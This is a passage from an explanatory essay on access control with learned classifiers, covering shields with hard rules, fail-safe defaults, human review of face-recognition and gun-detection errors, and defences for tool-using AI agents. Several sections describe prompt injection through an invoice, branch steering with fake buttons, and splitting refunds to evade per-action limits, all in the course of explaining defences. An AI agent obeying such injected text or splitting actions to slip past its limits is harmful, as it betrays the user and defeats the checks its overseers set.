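The caps on attempts work well against strangers. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, even 100 independent tries give a stranger only about a 1% chance of a match. The caps also prevent a long search for tiny pixel changes on the live system, although an attacker can still search on another copy of the product.

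A good fake is another matter. If each try with it has a 7% chance, ten independent tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

The other 90 tries would add only 45 minutes of delay and make success almost certain. The physical authenticator therefore provides most of the protection against a prepared attacker. The caps also count only consecutive failures, so at a door that Marta opens every morning, the count would reset every day.

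The non-biometric alternative helps the company more than it hinders the attacker. Marta has another way in when the corridor is dark, so the company can keep a strict threshold. She also needs the alternative if somebody disables face recognition by deliberately using up all the tries. But an attacker can choose it too. A badge alone would make the camera pointless, while a badge with a PIN would still require two factors.

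### A refusal the classifier cannot overrule

NIST's rules assume that the face is one piece of evidence among several. A company can go further and forbid some requests regardless of any learned component's output. Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied this design for programs that learn from earlier access decisions. The learned program proposes to grant or refuse each request. The enforcement point is a small fixed program, called a shield, that then compares the request with a list of hard rules and refuses it if any rule matches. At the server room, one hard rule might forbid all entry between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

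Let H be the event that a request really meets a forbidden condition. Let ε be the probability, given H, that the data reaching the shield hide this condition. Then

P(grant | H) ≤ ε

The proof takes two lines:

1. If the data show the condition, the shield refuses, so the probability of a grant is 0.
2. If the data hide it, which has probability ε, the learned program decides and grants with some probability p ≤ 1, so P(grant | H) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × p ≤ ε.

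The bound holds even if an attacker completely controls the learned program, but only if the shield's code is correct and every request passes through the shield.

The bound is useful only if ε is small, and ε depends on where the shield gets its data. Suppose a hard rule forbids entry to anyone who has left the company, and a dismissed administrator gets the matcher to report "Marta", the name of a current employee. If the shield checks the employment record for the name the matcher reports, it misses the dismissal whenever the attack succeeds. ε then equals the attack success rate, and the shield adds no protection. If the shield instead takes the identity from a cryptographic badge, fooling the camera does not change ε.

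Hard rules must therefore use attested data, meaning data that a trusted source vouches for and the attacker cannot alter. The badge's record and the building's clock could qualify, but a label from the classifier could not. Attested data may still be wrong, as the signed reports in the drone study were.

Missing data can also hide a forbidden condition. Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested this on an invented policy of 15 rules for access to a critical resource. When requests lacked attributes, the shield failed to block 59.8% of the requests it should have refused (ε = 0.598). A learned program that approved everything would have let all of these through, while an honestly trained one granted 2.8%. The 59.8% measures exposure in one artificial test and does not estimate how often real systems grant forbidden requests.

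Saltzer and Schroeder expected rules that list exclusions to fail in this way, which is known as failing open. A rule that refuses only badges reported lost will accept a badge whose status is missing. The shield could refuse badges with no status, but then a database failure would lock everyone out.

### Hard rules that forbid too much

Hard rules are also often written incorrectly. Sarghaleh and Hazrati used five public access policies that exist as both ordinary prose and formal rules. Three language models and one of the two researchers turned the prose into hard rules, and a program checked each one against every possible request.

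One policy includes the sentence "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices," but another part of it lets auditors read invoices. The word "only" applied to just one subsection, so the hard rule was wrong to refuse everyone outside sales.

Of the 23 rules the researcher transcribed from explicit restrictions like this, 16 (70%) blocked something the policy allows. The three language models had error rates of 50%, 58% and 66%. In 97% of the conflicts examined, a different rule from the one transcribed had granted the request. If used unchecked, the complete rule sets would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access the policies grant. Twelve of the 113 rules the language models wrote gave no protection because they did not apply to any possible request.

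Only two of the five policies contained explicit restrictions, and all three models came from Anthropic. The researcher had also seen the audit results. The 50% to 70% range is therefore weak evidence of how often professional administrators make this mistake, but the conflicts are real and easy to overlook.

A complete check finds all of these conflicts. The largest policy had 794,250 possible requests, and checking the researcher's rules against all five policies took about a tenth of a second on an old laptop. If a rule wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests, testing 1,000 random requests instead will miss the error about half the time. But the complete check requires a formal statement of who should have access, which a company that relies on a learned program may not have.

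Checked rules can still miss most wrongful grants. In one policy, the learned program granted about 41% of the requests that the checked rules forbade. The shield stopped all of these without blocking any legitimate access. But the rules covered only 4.2% of possible requests, so the overall rate of wrongful grants fell only from 30.3% to 28.4%. The unchecked rules reduced it to 8.0%, so a company that measured only wrongful grants would have preferred them, but they also blocked 53.8% of legitimate access.

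### A simple controller for a complex machine

Sarghaleh and Hazrati name the Simplex architecture as a forerunner of their shield. In a Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A switch transfers control to a second controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify, before the machine reaches a state from which the second controller could no longer keep it safe.

For example, a warehouse truck travels at v = 3 m/s, can brake at a = 2 m/s², and takes t = 0.1 seconds to start braking. It needs

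vt + v²/2a = 0.3 + 2.25 = 2.55 metres

to stop. The simple controller could have its own distance sensor and brake whenever something ahead comes within that distance, plus a margin for the time between measurements. The main software may label the object a person, a plastic bag or nothing at all, because the simple controller uses only the distance. An adversarial pattern on a T-shirt would then have no effect on the stop, as long as the distance sensor still detected the person. However, the truck would also stop for real plastic bags, and perhaps for dust.

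Volvo's factory-fitted braking could have provided similar protection in Tempe if Uber had not switched it off. The simple scheduling program in the drone study also took over when the main system's data became suspect.

Such a controller needs a safe state it can always reach. For a warehouse truck, stopping is usually enough, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The controller also needs its own sensor, separate from the main one. If it used the main software's list of detected objects, it would miss whatever the main software missed.

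### Plans that untrusted text cannot rewrite

A software agent needs protection from text that an attacker may have written. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads such text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL extends an earlier design by Simon Willison with labels that track where information came from.

Suppose Marta asks her agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and email the amount to the accounts department. A privileged language model receives only her request and writes a short program to do this. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a policy.

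An instruction in the invoice to forward Marta's files never reaches the privileged model, so it does not change the plan. In another task, the agent might have to look up the recipient's address in a document. An attacker could put a false address there, but its label would show that it came from the document, so the policy could block the email.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and completed a comparable share of tasks. But separating the models does not ensure that the data is true, so if the invoice gives a false amount, the agent may still email that amount to the correct recipients. PIPES addresses part of this problem by checking whether a source is entitled to supply a given kind of fact.

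*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents, where one agent's answer may carry an attacker's text to another. Agents complete fewer tasks under the design, but the paper predicts that this gap will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Agents that use a mouse are harder to protect because their plans have to depend on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes out alternative branches in advance, such as what to do if a login page appears. The perception model then reports which situation it has found. An attacker cannot add steps to the plan, but a fake button can mislead the perception model into choosing a dangerous branch that the plan already contains. The paper calls this branch steering. Its defences are to compare the screenshot with the page's underlying code and to check that several models agree.

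*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that instead limits what each branch can do. COBRA uses approved descriptions of a website's operations to set in advance which destinations, tools and values each branch may use. Fixed programs then check every outgoing web request and tool call against those limits. Unlike screen coordinates, web requests show what a click does, since approving a loan sends a different request from posting a comment.

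An attacker can still mislead the agent within the limits. For example, if a branch may order from either of two suppliers, a false price could lead the agent to choose the wrong one. A click that changes only a local file might send no web request for COBRA to check.

Each of these designs has to establish whose instruction led to an action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command to delete a file can be routine maintenance or an attack, depending on who asked for it and why. It defines functions that would identify which input caused an action and where that input came from, but does not claim that perfect versions of these functions exist.

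Even if a system checks each action correctly, it may miss the combined effect of several actions. An agent allowed to refund up to €50 per refund can give away €10,000 in 200 refunds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies enforcement while the agent is running and limits on combined actions as the two main unresolved gaps.

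### Small privileges first, and time to object

A system can have responses other than full access and denial. The invented policy in the access-control audit also allowed monitored access, temporary access and escalation, which refuses the request for now and refers it elsewhere. A door could admit people with low match scores only to the lobby. This would help with someone like Owen, who scores 0.84 by chance, but an attacker who can raise the score would still get full access.

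A system can give a face record more access as the record gets older, a limit that is harder to defeat with a better image. Suppose a new record opens only the lobby for its first week, and an intruder enrols his own face under the name of Priya, the new administrator, on the Friday before she starts. On Monday, Priya will probably discover that the company already has a face under her name, while the intruder's record still can't open the server room. Priya would also have to wait a week for full access.

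A refusal rate can understate how much inconvenience a system causes, because it leaves out escalated requests. In tests on Sarghaleh and Hazrati's invented policy, one cautious version refused only 0.005% of legitimate requests outright but escalated 75.7%. A company has to count both, because an employee waiting for an answer cannot work either.

Delaying a high-stakes action gives the real account owner time to object. A bank might hold the first payment to a new recipient for a day and notify the customer at a phone number that has long been on file. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of passing the face check, and the customer fails to object in 30% of cases. The hold then reduces the expected loss on a €10,000 payment from €2,000 to €600. It also delays honest customers' payments, and its benefit disappears if the attacker can change the phone number first.

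Some actions are reversible. A computer can keep files for 30 days after an agent deletes them, and a company can cancel an order before it ships. This works only if somebody notices the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder compared relying on a record of a break-in to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. They warned that computer break-ins usually leave no physical damage and that a clever attacker can erase the records. A door log that contains only "Marta" would not show Owen's visit even if nobody had altered it.

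A company cannot take back data that an intruder has copied, so it should demand the strongest evidence before letting anyone read that data.

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

The server-room door fails closed if it stays locked when the camera breaks, and fails open if it unlocks. The term "fail-safe" can be confusing because locksmiths use it for a lock that opens when the power goes out, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults deny access.

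A simple comparison shows which default is better. Let q be the probability that a doubtful request is harmful. Failing closed has the lower expected cost if

q × cost of a wrongful acceptance > (1 − q) × cost of a wrongful refusal

Suppose 1% of doubtful visitors to the server room are intruders, an intrusion costs €100,000, and a refusal costs €20 because Marta has to fetch a guard. The expected cost is €1,000 per doubtful visitor if the door opens and about €20 if it stays shut, so it should stay shut.

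An attacker can change q by causing the failure. If the door opens whenever the camera stops working, an intruder only has to cover the lens. A risk estimate based on ordinary camera faults would not include this.

A fire exit must open from the inside, because nearly everyone who pushes the door wants to leave and a refusal could kill them, but it can stay locked from the outside. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* uses an emergency exit to illustrate fail-safe defaults, because outsiders cannot enter through it and insiders may use it only in an emergency. A server room can follow the same pattern by requiring a face match and a badge to enter but only a push on a mechanical bar to leave, so that no classifier has to recognise a fire or the person escaping from it.

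A locked door stays locked if its software refuses to act on a doubtful input, but a moving car continues at its current speed, which at 45 mph means another 20 metres every second. Uber's one-second delay before braking had this effect in Tempe. But braking hard for every doubtful object could cause a rear-end collision.

The safe default therefore depends on what the car is doing. At speed, the car might slow gently and leave more space while its sensors take more readings. Once it has stopped after a collision, it should usually stay still because someone may be underneath, a default that Cruise's software lacked in San Francisco.

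## Does a human reviewer stop the error?

When a classifier gives no answer, or a bank holds a suspicious payment, the case usually goes to a person. Human review is probably the most commonly proposed remedy for a classifier's mistakes, with good reason. A guard at the server-room door might know that Marta is on holiday, or notice that the face in front of the camera is printed on paper. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, point out that people can spot suspicious behaviour, use other information to rule out a match, and switch to another procedure when the technology fails.

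A perturbation is also hard to design against a person, because the attacker works out the pattern from a model's scores or gradient, which a guard doesn't provide. People can easily read the altered digits that fooled classifiers, and a guard would probably find it odd if a visitor had coloured light on his face.

Whether a human reviewer stops the error depends largely on whether they know the person. A guard who sees Marta every day would be unlikely to mistake Owen for her, because people recognise familiar faces very accurately. A clerk in a remote office has to compare two pictures of strangers, which is far harder. The clerk would also struggle to spot a good deepfake of Priya, because its maker meant it to fool people as well as software.

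### Passport officers and strangers' faces

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office. Thirty officers sat at their desks while 34 students came up in turn. For each student, the officer saw a photograph for ten seconds and judged whether it showed that student. About half of the photographs showed somebody else. The officers accepted 14% of these and rejected 6% of the rest.

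Real fraud would be harder to catch. The genuine photographs were only days old, and the researchers had to choose each false one from a small group of students, whereas a thief can look for a victim who resembles him.

The officers had more than eight years' experience on average, but those with longer service did no better. In a later test with pairs of photographs, 27 officers were no more accurate overall than 38 students, although the officers took much longer over each pair. Individual scores ranged from below 70% to 100% on tasks where guessing would give 50%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by ability. They suspect that experience teaches officers little because officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right.

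The task gets harder when software searches a database, because the software picks out the people who look most alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to check lists of such candidates against real passport photographs. Untrained participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists. Passport officers who checked about 60 lists a day at work did no better.

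By comparison, the median matcher in the DHS rally wrongly accepted far fewer impostors, even demographically similar ones. The tests differed, but a clerk who repeats the matcher's comparison probably adds little protection against a lookalike such as Owen. The clerk would be more useful against an intruder in specially printed glasses, who may look nothing like Priya to a person.

### When the machine answers first

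Reviewers often see the machine's answer next to the pictures. To test how this affects their judgment, Howard and colleagues asked 376 volunteers whether each of 12 difficult pairs of faces showed the same person. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers attributed the labels to a computer for one group and to a human for the other. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels contained no information about the right answer. The results leave out 33 volunteers who misjudged pairs of well-known celebrities.

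| Label | Different people judged "same" | Same person judged "same" | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell the pairs apart from how readily they answer "same". If H is the share of true matches they accept and F the share of false ones, then

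d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The differences in d′ were within the margin of error, so the labels did not measurably reduce people's ability to distinguish faces. The labels did change c, which works like the threshold at the server-room door. After seeing the label "same person", volunteers accepted a weaker resemblance as a match. The effect was almost identical for labels from a computer and from a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's.

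When an input fools a matcher into outputting "same", that label makes a human reviewer more likely to agree and miss the error. A company that multiplied the matcher's error rate by the reviewer's unaided error rate would therefore overestimate its protection.

The labels in this experiment were no better than chance, however, and a good matcher is nearly always right. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier study in which labels based on a real system's scores made people more accurate than they were unaided. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* also finds that the software helps people with mismatches when mismatches are rare, but that it can bias people's decisions. It calls the performance of human-algorithm teams "far from ideal".

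Telling reviewers to ignore the label may not be enough. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) describes an experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even though they were told to disregard them. Judging by its title, the time-pressure study found that people in a hurry rely on the machine more.

### One real alert in 106

Reviewers of security alerts have a further difficulty, because nearly everything they see is harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 to a bank is an attack, and a detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of legitimate requests. The probability that a flagged request is an attack is

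(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094

or about one in 106. The table shows what happens to a million requests if the reviewer makes errors at the same rates as the passport officers.

| | Attacks | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 |
| Refused after review | 82 | 600 |

If the bank refused every flagged request, it would stop 95 attacks and turn away almost 10,000 honest customers. The reviewer spares about 9,400 of those customers but lets in 13 more attackers. The five attacks that the detector missed never reach the reviewer. Reviewing alerts this way makes a sensitive detector bearable for customers, but it cannot stop more attacks than automatic refusal would.

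The figure of 82 is probably too high. About half of the test photographs in the passport office were false, so officers had reason to expect fraud. The bank's reviewer, at one minute per alert, sees one real attack every hour and three quarters on average. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy would not show that the alerts were going unread.

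Fysh and Bindemann cite several experiments in which people got worse at spotting mismatched faces during a single long session. Breaks may not solve this, since *Face matching in a long task* reports that neither enforced rest nor moving people between desks maintained their accuracy.

A detector that flagged only 0.1% of legitimate requests would help, because about one alert in 12 would then be real. The bank could also mix known fakes into the queue and tell reviewers which ones they missed, giving them the feedback that passport officers lack.

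### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, security software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of crisps held by 16-year-old student Taki Allen for a gun. Nobody had tried to fool the software, and the mistake gave nobody access to anything. Both this mistake and the one behind the wrongful arrest described below led to false accusations, but in each case people had a chance to stop the error.

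The software, Omnilert, searches images from the school system's cameras for possible firearms. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's Inspector General for Education found that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. But a company spokesperson said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun.

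School safety staff are supposed to examine each alert and either cancel it or validate it and notify the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
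| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers were right and took no more than two minutes, but the principal had also received the alert. School administrators get alerts and cancellations for information only, and the principal was not supposed to decide whether to call the police. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation, which came in another text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

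In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. By then the software's doubtful detection had been reported as an armed person, with no mention that three people had rejected it.

The safety office could not enforce its decision to cancel an alert, because the alert could reach the police without going through the office. Cancelling it closed the official route, but the principal could still report it by phone. WMAR also reports that the inspector general found the school system loses control of notifications once the police are involved.

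The Banner reports that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police, a proportion similar to the bank's. The inspector general recommended that staff read alerts in the Omnilert app instead of in text messages, and that the school system reconsider how many people receive them and train school leaders and police twice a year. The investigation found no racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather disputes this and questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

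### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Face recognition has contributed to more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In one of the best-documented cases, Angela Lipps of Tennessee was arrested on 14 July 2025 for bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited.

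Someone had used a fake ID in a related fraud in neighbouring West Fargo. Police there ran the photograph on the card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. Even at a false match rate of one in a million, comparing a face with a billion others would produce about 1,000 false matches. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026) reports that the software identified a potential suspect with features similar to Lipps's, and that West Fargo police passed this on to Fargo. West Fargo did not have enough evidence to charge anyone itself.

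Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also submitted the surveillance photographs of the person at the bank. The police chief later explained, in remarks quoted in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, that the photograph on a fake ID might not show the person using it. So even a correct match would only have identified the person pictured on the ID.

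The investigation lacked two independent checks. Fargo police did not at first send the surveillance photographs to the state intelligence centre, whose staff are trained in face recognition. When they finally did, the centre named other potential suspects. Lipps's lawyers also say they have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she was in North Dakota at the time. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee, but her own lawyer found them only after her extradition. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day after more than five months.

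A detective, the state's attorney's office and a judge had all handled the case before her arrest, but they relied on the same report, so their reviews were not independent checks.

Lipps sued for $10 million in September 2026. The city and the detective deny breaking the law and say investigators did not rely on face recognition alone, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The city admits that it had no written policy on the technology and gave no training in it. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee was also for unrelated probation violations. In early December the city asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*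 (2026).

Fargo's police have since restricted their use of face recognition. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists five temporary rules, including that a commander must approve each search and that only state or federal bodies may run it. None of the rules requires detectives to establish where a suspect was at the time of the crime.

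A policy of treating face recognition matches only as leads may not prevent wrongful arrests. Police in Florence, Kentucky, already had such a policy, according to the complaint of a man they arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. He later showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

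### When review helps

For a reviewer to stop an error, several things have to go right:

P(stopped) = P(sees the evidence) × P(judges correctly) × P(can refuse) × P(refusal takes effect)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 90%, the reviewer stops only 66% of errors.

The reviewer needs the original evidence, not just a name in a door log or the photograph on a fake ID. A person checking a software agent's clicks would likewise need a picture of the real display.

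Reviewers can judge correctly more easily before they see the algorithm's result. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners could decide independently and a third party could combine their answer with the algorithm's. This takes more time than confirming a label. It also works poorly if reviewers receive only flagged cases, since they can infer the algorithm's result. The bank would have to include some unflagged requests, and reviewers might also catch a few of the attacks the detector missed.

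A reviewer also needs time and the authority to reject the system's decision. The operator in Tempe had about a second to react after the car's software identified the danger, which is too little for anyone who is not already watching the road. A bank clerk can take longer if the payment is on hold.

A human reviewer can have evidence of an error and still not act on it, as happened in Reno, Nevada, in 2023. A casino's facial recognition system matched a visitor to a banned man. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the visitor carried several IDs in a name other than the banned man's, including a driving licence with his photograph. The police officer asked his supervisor, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could settle the visitor's identity. According to the complaint, the officer later testified that such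 an arrest required corroboration and that there was none.

Finally, a reviewer's refusal has to reach the people or systems that would act. At Kenwood, 15 people had already received the alert when it was cancelled. A safer system fails closed, taking no action until a reviewer approves it. Gun alerts would go only to the safety office, and police dispatchers would act only on alerts the office had validated. But the police would then hear of a real gunman a minute or two later, and much later if nobody in the safety office was watching.
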